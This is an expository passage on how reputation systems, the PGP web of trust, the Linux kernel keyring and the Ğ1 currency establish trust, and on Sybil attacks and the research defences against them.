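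Skarbek's history can't fully separate the effect of inmate numbers from the effects of the drug trade and racial conflict, which changed over the same decades. His later book, *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020), compares places instead. California's women's prisons hold far fewer people and have no gangs of this type. Prisons in England mostly lack them too, and inmates there often come from the same area and can ask around about each other. Since English prisons are also crowded, social distance between inmates seems a better explanation for the gangs than crowding.

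### Which written records are enough

Written records can carry news that a large group can't pass on by word of mouth. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) asked how much those records have to contain in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*. In their model, people in a huge population meet in random pairs and see only each other's records. Their positive results on cooperation apply when people expect to be around for a long time and records contain few mistakes.

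The simplest record lists only what its owner did. Clark and colleagues call this a first-order record and give eBay and Amazon's marketplace as examples. People reading such a record can't tell cheating from justified punishment. If Anna cheats Boris, a known cheat, her record shows only that she cheated, and she loses as much later income as if she had cheated someone honest.

Let *m* be that loss, and let *g* = *a* − 1 be what a trader gains by cheating an honest partner. Anna will be honest with honest people only if *m* is greater than *g*. She will cheat Boris only if *m* is less than *b*, the loss she would suffer by being honest with him. Both conditions can hold only if *g* < *b*. They can't both hold when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, because *g* is then also 1. Milgrom and colleagues' traders stayed honest at those values because they knew whether a partner had broken the rule or had been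 punishing someone who did.

If *g* is 1 or more, *g* < *b* is not enough, and *b* has to exceed *g* + *g*². A temptation of 1.5, for example, requires a *b* above 3.75. These thresholds are for equilibria in which two partners never settle on an outcome when both would prefer another stable one.

Real people would probably use something cruder, such as counting complaints. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, studied the rule "deal honestly with anyone who has fewer than *K* marks, if you have fewer than *K* yourself". If *K* is too low, mistaken marks eventually make honest people outcasts. If it is too high, newcomers can cheat freely for years. The rule can work if *g* < *b*/(1 + *b*), and the share of members in good standing can then approach but not exceed *b*/(1 + *b*). With *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.5 that limit is 71%, so at most about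 half of all meetings are between two members in good standing.

A second-order record, which also shows how each past partner behaved, fixes most of this. On Airbnb, for example, users can look up the feedback that a guest's hosts left and the feedback on those hosts. Members can then excuse anyone who cheated a cheater, and honest dealing becomes sustainable whatever the values of *g* and *b*.

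Another solution matters more for shopping. If people can refuse a deal, and nobody gains by refusing an honest partner, first-order records are enough. Members can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, so the record needs to penalise only actual cheating. On eBay, for example, a buyer who distrusts a seller doesn't buy.

All of this assumes that a record stays with its owner. In an earlier paper, *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (2019), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky showed that if players can erase their records, first-order information supports no cooperation in any strict equilibrium, where everybody has a positive reason to follow the rules. People can erase a record by opening a new account. Somebody also has to write the records truthfully. Clark and colleagues thought this fairly easy to arrange for simple records, because a person who reports only on a partner's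 conduct does not affect his own standing and has no reason to lie.

### What a good rating is worth, and why nearly everyone has one

In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and three colleagues, one of them an established eBay seller, measured what buyers would pay for a good record. The seller offered matched lots of vintage postcards, one under his usual name and the other under a new name created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more. In a smaller experiment, new names with one or two complaints did no worse than those with none.

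A seller who abandons his name loses the premium. Suppose he makes one $100 sale a month and discounts future income by 1% a month. By the formula for a good name, a monthly premium of $8.10 is worth about $800. That will keep him from taking the money for one postcard without sending it, but not from collecting $5,000 in orders and disappearing. The 8.1% premium comes from a single seller of cheap collectibles, and buyers of expensive goods may well pay more for a record.

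Ratings work only if they also let buyers tell sellers apart. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback and the average was above 99%. Many dissatisfied buyers had left no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided positive ratings by all sales, not only rated ones. If two sellers each made 100 sales with no complaints, but one got 70 positive ratings and the other 30, both would show 100% on the site. On this measure, they would score 70% and 30%. The average seller scored about 64%.

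They tested the measure by ranking sellers who scored well on it higher in the search results of some randomly chosen buyers. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. The study also suggests why sellers don't police themselves. A disappointed buyer tends to leave eBay altogether, so much of the cost of bad service falls on other sellers.

Even people who do leave a rating are reluctant to harm the person they rate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) examines an online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The average score rose from below 4 stars out of 5 in 2007 to above 4.8 in 2016. Better work can't explain most of the increase, because the platform had also begun to ask employers for private ratings that freelancers would not see, and these did not rise in the same way. When the platform started to publish the private ratings in aggregate,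 they began to inflate too. Employers knew that a bad score could take away a freelancer's livelihood, and as the average rose, even four stars came to be seen as a bad score.

A rater may pity the person he is rating or fear a quarrel, even though Clark and colleagues were right that he has no stake in his own record here. A system in which everybody scores 4.8 can still expose a flagrant thief, but it is little help in choosing between two ordinary sellers.

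### Bought praise and machine-written praise

Sellers can also pay for ratings. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), watched private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product, post a five-star review and get their money back, sometimes with a small commission. They tracked about 1,500 such products. Ratings and sales went up during the campaigns. Afterwards the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor and real customers had been misled. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but often after the seller had already benefited.

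Writing the review was a small part of the seller's cost here, because the seller also refunded the whole purchase. Requiring a purchase is an effective barrier to fake reviews. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier found this in *Promotional Reviews* (2014) when they compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anybody could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Hotels with more reason to cheat had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and their close neighbours had relatively more bad ones.

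AI removes the work of writing a fake review, but not the expense of buying the product. Where reviewers don't have to buy the product, AI removes most of what still made faking reviews difficult. Readers can't be relied on to spot the fakes. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right about 51% of the time, no better than chance, and language models given the same task did no better.

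Estimates of how common such reviews are depend on detection software. The Transparency Company, which sells such software, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged about 14% of them likely fake and 2.3 million, or roughly 3%, at least partly AI-written. The company has an interest in a high number, but its software can only have counted the AI text it could recognise, and models have improved a lot since. Not every AI-written review is fake, because some honest customers use AI to tidy up their prose. A US rule in force since October 2024 lets the Federal Trade Commission fine businesses that buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, so the ratings again rely partly on the courts for protection.

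### Drug markets without documents or courts

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through anonymising software, where people sell mostly illegal drugs. Sellers hide their names, buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and nobody can go to court. These markets are the closest existing trial of a large market that runs on reputation without identity documents. They don't rely on reputation alone, though, because the site usually holds the buyer's money until the parcel arrives. Some sites have vanished with that money.

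Silk Road, the first large darknet market, ran from 2011 until the FBI closed it in 2013. Wojtek Przepiorka, Lukas Norbutas and Rense Corten analysed its sales in *Order without Law* (2017) and found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold more. A good reputation earned sellers money there, as it did on eBay, even though buyers and sellers were criminals using pseudonyms. The ratings were also as lopsided as eBay's. Nicolas Christin monitored the site for several months in 2012 and found that about 98% of the feedback was positive.

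In *Believe It When You See It* (2020), Norbutas, Stijn Ruiter and Corten found that buyers gave more weight to their own experience with a seller than to what strangers had written. This fits the theory, because two people who trade every month hardly need the rest of the community to enforce honesty between them. It also means that ordinary repeat business helps keep these markets orderly.

When the police close a market, its ratings disappear, but sellers have managed to carry their reputations to the next one. A seller publishes a public key, which lets anyone check the seller's digital signature, and posts the same key at the new site. Anyone who doubts that this is the same seller can ask for a signed message. Outside websites have collected sellers' ratings from several markets and matched them by key. In *Reputation Transferability across Contexts* (2020), Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten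 followed sellers from one market to another and found that those who arrived with a record from elsewhere did better than newcomers without one.

An AI program that imitates a famous seller's name, photographs and writing style would not fool a buyer who checks the signature. The key shows whether this is the same party as before, and the ratings give some idea of how that party will behave. Nobody in the market knows the seller's legal name or how many other accounts the seller runs. Buyers can accept this partly because a typical order is small and they hope to place another next month, whereas a bank or a landlord has much more at stake.

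## Vouching: how trust passes from a known person to a stranger

A buyer on a darknet market doesn't need to know who holds a seller's key, because the ratings belong to the key. But someone sending a confidential document to a particular journalist needs to know that the key is the journalist's. Anyone can generate a key and put the journalist's name on it, so finding a key under that name online doesn't prove who holds it. The sender and the journalist could meet and compare keys. If they can't, someone who knows them both can vouch for the key.

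Philip Zimmermann built this idea into PGP, the encryption program he first released in 1991. He expected people to collect signatures on their keys from friends and colleagues until chains of acquaintance connected nearly everybody, and he called the result a web of trust. His program led to the open standard OpenPGP, and GnuPG is the best-known free software that follows it.

### How a signature becomes an introduction

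Suppose Alice and Bob meet at a conference. Bob shows Alice the fingerprint of his public key, a 40-character string that software computes from the key and that in practice no other key will share. Alice is satisfied that he is Bob, either because she has known him for years or because she checks his passport. At home she downloads a key with Bob's name on it, checks that its fingerprint matches the one he showed her, and signs the key and the name together. Bob does the same with hers, and both publish their signatures.

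Carol knows Alice but has never met Bob. She can take Bob's key from any website, even one she doesn't trust, because it comes with Alice's signature. Carol has already checked Alice's key in person, so her software can confirm that Alice made the signature.

Whether Carol should accept the introduction depends on how careful Alice is. GnuPG therefore keeps two judgments apart. A key is valid for Carol if she has good reason to think that it belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is how far she relies on that person to check other people's keys, and she sets it by hand for each person, for example to "marginal" or "full". With the default settings, GnuPG treats a key as valid in any of these cases:

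- Carol signed it herself.
- One person whom she trusts fully signed it.
- Three people whom she trusts marginally signed it.

The signers' own keys have to be valid too, and the chain of signatures back to Carol's key can be at most five steps long.

Carol's full trust in Alice doesn't carry over to the people Alice vouches for. If Bob has signed Dan's key, Carol's software will accept it based on Bob's signature only if she has also decided to trust Bob's checks. To accept the key of somebody five steps away, she has to decide whether to trust the checks of the four people in between, most of whom she has probably never met. The OpenPGP standard does let Alice vouch for Bob as a judge of other people's keys, which would spare Carol the decision, but few people use that kind of signature.

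### How fast trust thins out

Suppose each link in a chain has a 95% chance of being right, meaning that the signer tied the correct key to the correct person. A chain of five links to Carol's key is right only if every link is, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If a second five-link chain leads to the same key and the two chains fail independently, the key is wrong only if both fail. The probability of that is about 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.05, so the probability that the key is Carol's rises to about 0.95.

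That calculation doesn't hold if the chains share a link. If both begin with Alice's signature on Bob's key and Alice was fooled, both fail. The table compares the cases.

| Links in each chain | One chain | Two chains, nothing shared | Two chains, first link shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

However many chains Carol finds, she can't get above 0.95 if all of them run through the same link.

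Chains can also depend on the same evidence even when they run through different people. If twenty people at a conference inspect the same forged passport and each signs its owner's key, the key has twenty signatures that all depend on one document. The same problem affects GnuPG's rule about three marginal signers. If each signer is right 80% of the time and they checked separately, the chance that at least one of them is right is 99.2%. If all three relied on the same card, it may be no better than 80%. GnuPG counts the signers but has no information about how they reached their opinions.

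Nobody has measured how often real signatures are wrong, and a chain's reliability depends heavily on the error rate assumed. If each link is 99% reliable, a chain of five is 95% reliable, but at 90% per link it drops to 59%. These averages describe honest mistakes better than attacks, because an impostor looks for the most careless person whose signature will be accepted.

### The Linux kernel's keyring

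The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone, probably has the most consequential web of trust in use. Developers around the world email changes to the maintainers who look after each part of the code. The maintainers pass batches of changes to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and decides what goes in.

In 2011 intruders broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel. The project could no longer trust its list of accounts, so it asked developers to prove their identities to one another. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, told them to make new keys and have as many other kernel developers as possible check the fingerprints and sign the keys in person. Signing after a phone call was acceptable only between people who knew each other extremely well. He suggested that signers consider whether they would testify in court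 to having talked to that person.

Since then, the administrators have assumed that an attacker may already control any of their servers. In *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, Ryabitsev explains that users should trust the developers and never the machines that host the code. A developer's signature on a release guarantees that a downloaded copy is identical to the one on the developer's computer, but not that the code is any good.

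The keys are in a public repository, along with diagrams of the signatures that connect each key to Torvalds's. To add a key, a developer needs a signature from at least one person whose key is already there, according to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, the project's instructions. That signature lets the administrators trace the new key back to Torvalds's. An account on kernel.org requires signatures from at least two account holders.

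The kernel's system differs from Zimmermann's design, in which every user starts from their own key and decides whom to trust. Kernel developers are all told to give Torvalds's key full trust, which under GnuPG's default rules makes valid only the keys that he signed himself. For other keys, developers in practice rely on the administrators, who look at the signatures before adding a key to the curated list. The administrators therefore make many of the decisions that Zimmermann's software would have left to each user.

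### What the signers looked at

Kernel developers never fully agreed on what a signature certifies. Bunk and Eigler (2011) argued about it on the project's mailing list a few days after Anvin's message. Adrian Bunk, a former contributor, held that by signing a key you certify that you compared its name with a photo identity card. Frank Eigler answered that people can mean whatever they like by a signature. A signature on a stranger's key gave him no proof of how thoroughly the signer had checked, so he considered an identity reliable only if he had checked it himself.

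Ts'o (2011), another longtime kernel developer, then described how he had certified Torvalds's key, the most important of all. The two talked on the phone, and Ts'o signed the key after recognising Torvalds's way of speaking. He had never seen Torvalds's government identity documents, but he trusted the head of the Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds, to have had them checked as US employment law requires. Ts'o wrote that any American high-school student knows how easy it is to get a fake ID, and he was far surer of Torvalds than he would have been of someone whose key was signed after a quick look at an official-seeming card at a conference.

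Strangers who meet at key-signing parties usually check each other's identity documents because they have nothing else to go on. One developer who commented on the kernel's plans at LWN (2011), a Linux news site, called it stupid to inspect passports from countries one has never visited, since one can't tell whether they were freshly printed. Martin Krafft, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, had tested this at a signing party in 2006. He presented an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a state, and people still signed his key.

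When strangers signed each other's keys after checking passports, the web of trust passed on an identity check that a state had made, so this kind of vouching could not replace state documents. Any forgery that fooled the first signer was passed along every chain of trust that included that signature. Meeting in person did add some protection, because signers could handle the document and compare it with the person in front of them, and an AI-generated image would not have helped a forger there.

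Signatures from old colleagues replaced documents entirely. The kernel project now asks for this kind of signature. *Getting a kernel.org account* gives the purpose as building a web of trusted contributors, "not to verify someone's government-issued credentials". The signer in effect states "I have worked with this person and I vouch for their identity". Unlike a passport, this confirms that the person with this key is the same party who has been sending patches for three years, under whatever name.

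AI has made remote vouching harder. Developers who cannot travel may hold a video call with at least two account holders who have met them or worked with them. The applicant sends the key in advance and reads its fingerprint aloud during the call so the account holders can check that it matches. Before signing the key, they have to recognise the applicant by appearance or by talking about shared work, such as old patches and discussions. Under the instructions, account holders should insist on a camera and watch for deepfakes, since a place in the keyring is valuable to attackers.

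Talking about old patches is a weaker test than it sounds, because the kernel's mailing lists are public and go back decades, and an impostor with a language model can consult all of them during the call. A question about something that happened over dinner would be much better. Voice-cloning software now defeats Ts'o's method of recognising a voice on the phone, as the Fideuram case showed.

Torvalds was relying on similar cues in 2011. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, he wrote that "*real* trust comes from people, not from signatures". He had checked a few signatures after the break-in, but he was mostly reassured by reading the changes and the emails and seeing people act as he expected. That was sensible when imitating a colleague's emails and coding habits for months took rare skill. A program can now do much of that, so signatures are more valuable than he thought.

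### Genuine is not the same as reliable

Bunk had his own reason for wanting clear rules. He had left kernel development after several quarrels, and in 2011 he asked for his kernel.org account back because people were still writing to his old address there. He offered to have Torvalds sign his key, if necessary, the next time Torvalds was in Helsinki. A fellow developer asked him how a signature would change the fact that "your personal trust value in this community is exactly ZERO" (quoted in Bunk, 2011).

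Bunk wanted the project to confirm that he was the same man who had used that address, and Torvalds's signature would have settled that about as well as anything could. But the other developer knew who he was and objected to him because of his past behaviour, an objection that no number of signatures on a key would have answered.

Someone who signs a key vouches only that it belongs to a particular person. Saying "she is reliable" vouches for her conduct, and trust in conduct is much harder to pass along. Identity is a fact, so Alice and Carol will agree on it if both check properly, but reliability depends on the task, the temptation and how recently anyone checked. Alice may know that Bob writes good software and have no idea whether he would repay a loan.

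Trust weakens more along a chain when people vouch for conduct than when they vouch for identity. If Alice trusts Bob as a programmer and Bob trusts Dan as a drinking companion, Alice has no reason to trust Dan in either role, even if both statements are honest. The kernel's rule that signers should have worked with the applicant deliberately combines vouching for identity with vouching for conduct, since few people will sign the key of a colleague they believe to be a saboteur. But the signer explicitly vouches only for identity, and an impostor who does good work for long enough can also earn a signature, as the XZ attack showed.

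### Why the kernel wants to replace it

The project is dissatisfied for several reasons, including privacy. A web of trust works only if everybody can see who signed whose key. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* (2026), by LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's arm for this kind of technology, points out that people often have reasons to keep some of their relationships private. The kernel's diagrams effectively show which developers have met, which would also help anyone planning to impersonate one of them.

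Vouching also takes labour. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who wrote the kernel's PGP guide, maintains the repository of kernel developers' keys. Administrators add updated keys by hand, which can take days. The Linux Foundation considers this work justified for the kernel but not for its hundreds of other projects.

Most keys also have an expiry date, after which the project's tools reject signatures made with them, so kernel.org sends its account holders three reminders in the month before. Replacing an old key is more trouble than extending its expiry date, because other people's signatures vouch only for the old key and the owner has to collect new ones. In a discussion that Foxboron, a developer, started on the kernel's social network in December 2025, one participant complained that many maintainers had not changed their signing keys in over ten years, and blamed the habit of treating a key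 as a person's identity.

Old signatures can also become less secure, which weakens a chain of trust even if everyone in it still stands by what they signed. Many old signatures rely on SHA-1, a method of condensing a message into a short code before signing it. In 2017, researchers showed how to defeat SHA-1. Kleine-König warns in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* that GnuPG and similar programs no longer treat it as secure, and that this affects the kernel's web of trust.

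The proposed successor replaces the public signatures with relationship credentials, which two people issue to each other and keep on their own devices. It had some support inside the project, including from Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, who helped present it in a session listed in LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026). But when Leemhuis, who works on the kernel, posted the plan, somebody asked whether it wasn't simply PGP's web of trust, a thirty-year-old idea.

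The sponsors wanted a version ready for a decision by October 2026, when kernel developers met in Prague. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) announced a demonstration on 7 October of a system they described as ready for kernel.org to adopt. The foundation wanted maintainers to review it at their summit, scheduled for 8 October, and the programme of Open Source Summit Europe (2026) listed another talk on the idea for 9 October.

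After the meetings, kernel.org's instructions still described the PGP keyring and asked newcomers for signatures that lead back to Torvalds. In December 2025, Ryabitsev had hoped to have the replacement within a couple of months and a way out of OpenPGP by mid-2026. He had remarked that an established web of trust is hard to replace for the same reason everyone is still on Facebook. Kernel.org now accepts a hardware security key for logging in, but applicants must sign the request with a PGP key.

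### A currency that admits people by vouching

The Ğ1 (pronounced "June"), a digital currency that started in France in March 2017, needs its web of trust to establish that each member is a living person with only one account. This is a harder task, and one the kernel's developers have never had to worry much about. The currency's software, Duniter, creates the same amount of new money for every member every day, so anybody with two memberships would collect twice.

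A newcomer needs certifications from five existing members. Each member can issue at most one certification every five days and have no more than 100 in force at a time. Certifications lapse after two years, and members have to renew their membership every year. All members accept a licence under which they should certify only people they know well and can reach in several different ways, and should make sure the person controls the key. The licence does not require a passport.

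At least 80% of the well-connected members must also be able to reach the newcomer through a chain of no more than five certifications. A member is well connected if they have both given and received a minimum number of certifications. That minimum is the fifth root of the number of members, rounded up, so it is six for a community of 3,126 to 7,776 people. The limit on chain length stops a remote cluster of accounts from certifying one another indefinitely at the edge of the network.

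The limits slow fraud but don't prevent it. Five members conspiring together could certify one fictitious person every five days, or 73 in the first year, and would reach the ceiling of 100 after about 16 months. Honest certifiers also aren't fully independent, because a newcomer's five contacts are likely to belong to the same local group and may have met the newcomer at the same market.

The more basic difficulty is that people can vouch for positive facts more easily than for negative ones, such as that someone has only one account. Five people in Toulouse can be quite certain that Robert exists and that the key is his, but they can't know whether five others in Lille certified the same man last year as Bertrand. Someone who knows him in both places has to notice the duplicate, or someone has to compare faces or documents across the whole membership, which the designers wanted to avoid.

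The Ğ1 has grown to several thousand members, most of them in France, and has run since 2017 without any publicly known collapse from fake accounts. That is mildly encouraging, but nobody knows how many duplicate accounts went unnoticed. Cheating also earns little, because people use the currency mainly to trade food, second-hand goods and services, and it is hard to convert into euros. A fraudster who can open bank accounts in other people's names has little reason to spend months befriending strangers for an income in Ğ1.

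### Why it never reached ordinary users

Zimmermann meant his web of trust for everyone, but few people joined. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Four succeeded, and three sent the secret unencrypted. Managing trust is harder, because people also have to rate how carefully their acquaintances check identities. Even in his guide for kernel developers, who are highly technical, Ryabitsev writes that "very few people understand how the Web of Trust works".

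Most of those who did publish keys stayed unconnected. Alexander Ulrich and three colleagues, in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011), found about 2.7 million keys on the public servers. Only about 45,000 belonged to the largest group in which signatures led from every key to every other. A newcomer gains nothing from the web without signatures, and has to travel to meet existing members to collect them.

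The servers that spread the signatures then became a liability because they accepted signatures on any key from anyone and never deleted them. In 2019, vandals attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two OpenPGP developers, and GnuPG could not handle the keys properly. Most of the old servers have since shut down, so kernel developers now have to send their signatures directly to the administrators.

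Meanwhile, other methods gave people most of the benefit with almost no work. Browsers come with a list of companies they trust to confirm which key belongs to which website. Messaging apps such as Signal accept the first key they receive for a contact and warn the user if it later changes. GnuPG itself has adopted this approach, known as trust on first use. It fails if an impostor's key arrives first, and it doesn't establish who the contact is, but it reliably shows that this is the same party as before, which is what most people want from a chat app.

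In December 2025, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything still used what he called the "cobweb of trust". Somebody suggested Debian's keyring, and Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel. Developers in both projects need a recognised key to do their work, and most had colleagues who could vouch for them before they needed a signature.

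## Sybil attacks: one attacker with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape punishment. The attacker can write a thousand reviews, outvote a forum, or cheat under one name and continue under another. Five members of the Ğ1 currency in Toulouse can vouch that Robert exists, but they can't rule out that he is also registered as Bertrand in Lille. A program could just as easily pose as ten thousand people.

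The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. John Douceur introduced it to computer science in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, at a colleague's suggestion.

### Why a stranger can always be several strangers

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, asked how a computer on a large network can tell that two parties it has never met are different parties. It knows them only by the messages they send. To tell them apart, it can rely on a trusted agency, on its own tests, or on what others on the network tell it.

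The only test that could work is a task that one party could not do alone. For example, the tester could send each identity a different random number *y* and ask for two numbers, *x* and *z*, such that a scrambling function applied to *x*, *y* and *z* gives a result ending in thirty zeros. The only way to find them is trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can check the answer in one step. If the tester allows a minute because the weakest honest laptop needs that long, an attacker with 500 times that laptop's computing power can pass as 500 people.

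The tester also has to test everybody at the same time. If it tests them one by one, an attacker with even a weak laptop can pass as any number of people by solving a puzzle under one name, then another under the next.

Relying on other members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If members accept anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, an attacker who gets *q* identities in by any means can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Five conspirators could slowly do this in the Ğ1.

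An attacker can also exploit honest vouchers if they check identities at different times. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and accepts anyone vouched for by five of them (*q* = 5). The attacker can divide the members into 200 groups of five and introduce himself to each group under a different name. Each group checks him properly and vouches for him, so he gets 200 identities. Robert would do the same in Toulouse and Lille. A voting system that can withstand a third of its identities being crooked could then withstand only about one crooked party in 600.

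Douceur concluded that vouching keeps out false identities only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers. He thought a large system had no hope of meeting these conditions. He also noticed that systems described as having no central authority often relied on one that their designers had overlooked. One file-storage network identified computers by their internet addresses, which worked only because a central body controlled how addresses were handed out. A change to the address system, planned for privacy reasons, would have undermined this method.

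The argument is limited to complete strangers, and it shows only that some false identities will get in. A network can still require something scarce for each identity, most simply an entry fee, or tolerate some false identities and limit the harm they do.

For years, websites relied on human attention as the scarce resource. They asked visitors to read distorted letters, on the assumption that a person can do that only so many times a day. The test was never strong. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that an attacker could show the puzzles on his own website and have visitors solve them, and *SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013), a survey of such defences, put the cost of beating one at a fraction of a cent. Still, attention was the kind of resource Douceur was looking for, since nobody has 500 times as much of it as anyone else. AI programs can now read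 the letters, so an attacker no longer needs people to do it. A certificate that an issuer gives each person only once would restore the limit, but the issuer would then be the trusted agency that Douceur said was needed.

### One score for everybody

eBay shows the same percentage to every buyer who looks up a seller. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a score of this kind cannot be safe if it is "symmetric". A symmetric score, as the computer scientist Traupman explains the term, depends only on the pattern of links between members, so that swapping the members' names around changes nothing.

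The proof has an attacker copy the whole network. Suppose that in a network of 100 people Anna has the best score and Boris has a poor one. Boris opens 99 accounts, one for each of the other members, and links them to one another and to himself exactly as the real members are linked. If twelve people have vouched for Anna, twelve fakes vouch for the fake Anna. The network now has two identical halves that meet at Boris. Swapping the halves leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so any symmetric formula must give the fake Anna the same score as the real one. Boris now controls an account that scores as well as the best member's, and he needed only 99 free registrations to get it.

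Carol, an honest member, can do better if she scores people by how much trust reaches them from her. The fake half contains a copy of Carol, but the scores start from the real Carol, and every path from her to the fake Anna runs through Boris. As long as trust can only shrink along a path, the fake Anna can't score higher than Boris, so he gains nothing by inventing her.

EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, spreads trust outwards from a few members known to be honest, but fake accounts can still exploit it. In simulations by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), fakes improved their ranking by linking densely to one another, because EigenTrust favours accounts that many others point to.

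Cheng and Friedman described a family of safe scores based on paths and flows. But Carol and Dan may get different scores for the same seller, so the seller has no public score to display, and somebody with no ties to the network gets no score at all. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe a trade-off between making a reputation system general, doing without a trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks.

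A reputation system may be able to tolerate some gain from Sybil attacks, depending on how large that gain can grow. In 2011 Sven Seuken and David Parkes showed that reputation systems meeting three particular requirements can't prevent "strongly beneficial" attacks, in which, roughly, an attacker keeps taking more out without putting more in. In 2021 Stannat, Ileri and colleagues found that this result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit, and proposed a minimal set of requirements that a resistant system should meet.

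### The bridges between real members and fakes

Capacities make it easiest to see whether trust can grow as it passes through the network. Suppose each member gives each friend a capacity, the largest sum in euros that they would risk on that friend's word. Trust flows out from Carol along these links, and no link carries more than its capacity. The most trust that can reach a person is called the maximum flow. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that this equals the capacity of the smallest cut, the set of links with the least total capacity whose removal would separate Carol from that person.

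An attacker can create any number of fakes and give the links between them any capacity, but only honest members can create links from themselves to fakes. These links are the attack edges. If three honest members have each been fooled into trusting a fake with 5 euros, the cut between Carol and the fakes has a capacity of at most 15 euros. That limit holds even if a thousand fakes trust each other with a million euros apiece, so they get at most 0.015 euros each on average. Another thousand fakes would halve that average. To raise the total, the attacker has to fool a fourth person.

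The true limit may be lower. If Carol can reach two of the three dupes only through Alice, and she has given Alice a capacity of 6, then at most 6 of their combined 10 gets through, and the total is 11.

The limit of 15 applies to Carol's combined losses, so it holds only if she keeps a running total. If she instead allows each stranger 15, she can lose 15 to the first fake, 15 to the second, and 15,000 by the time she has dealt with all of them. The system therefore has to set capacity aside whenever she pays somebody and cancel that capacity if she is cheated. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the same rule to payments by AI agents.

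Systems like this limit what fake identities can take without removing them. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, call this Sybil tolerance and distinguish it from Sybil detection, which tries to find the fakes. Detection is more ambitious, and most of the research has focused on it.

### Finding the fakes by walking at random

Yu and colleagues started from the same bottleneck. If a thousand fake identities connect to the honest network through only three links, the network has an odd shape. Yu and colleagues looked for a way to exploit that shape without anyone having to see the whole network.

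In SybilGuard, members link only to people they know well, such as colleagues or relatives, and agree on a secret password with each of them in person or by phone. Each member also makes a fixed, random table that sets where a route goes next, based on which neighbor it came from. For example, every route from Alice might go on to Dan, and every route from Dan might go on to Eve. Routes that arrive from different neighbors always go on to different neighbors. The resulting routes look random, but once two of them cross the same link in the same direction, they follow the same path from then on.

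Every member sends routes through the network and registers a public key with everyone along the way. In a network of a million people, each route is about 2,000 steps long. To check a stranger, Carol looks for a member where one of the stranger's routes crosses one of hers, then asks that member whether the stranger's key is registered there. She accepts the stranger if enough of her routes pass this check.

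Honest routes nearly always cross, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If Carol and Dan each visited 2,000 random members out of a million, they would have a 98% chance of visiting at least one of the same members. Routes from the fakes can reach honest members only over an attack edge, and all routes that cross the same attack edge merge into one. Each member along that merged route has one registration slot for each number of steps a key may have travelled, so about 2,000 keys can register over one attack edge, however many fakes there are.

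With 500 attack edges, the fake identities would outnumber the million honest members. Beyond about 15,000 attack edges, the guarantee fails entirely because honest members' routes cross attack edges too often.

In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long routes with many short ones and compared only the last link of each. Short random walks are enough because, in a well-connected network, a walk's position soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point. Shorter routes leave fewer places for fakes to register, and Carol also limits how many strangers she accepts through each of her final links. The number of fakes accepted per attack edge then grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest members, *n*. In simulations with a million members, it was around 10.

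| Attack edges | Fakes accepted, SybilGuard | Fakes accepted, SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | No limit | 1,000,000 |

Because the logarithm grows slowly, a network of a billion people would admit about 15 fakes per edge instead of 10. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this type could reduce the number of fakes per edge below some constant, however large the network. So the method can't guarantee one account per person, and an attacker with one trusting friend could cast about ten votes.

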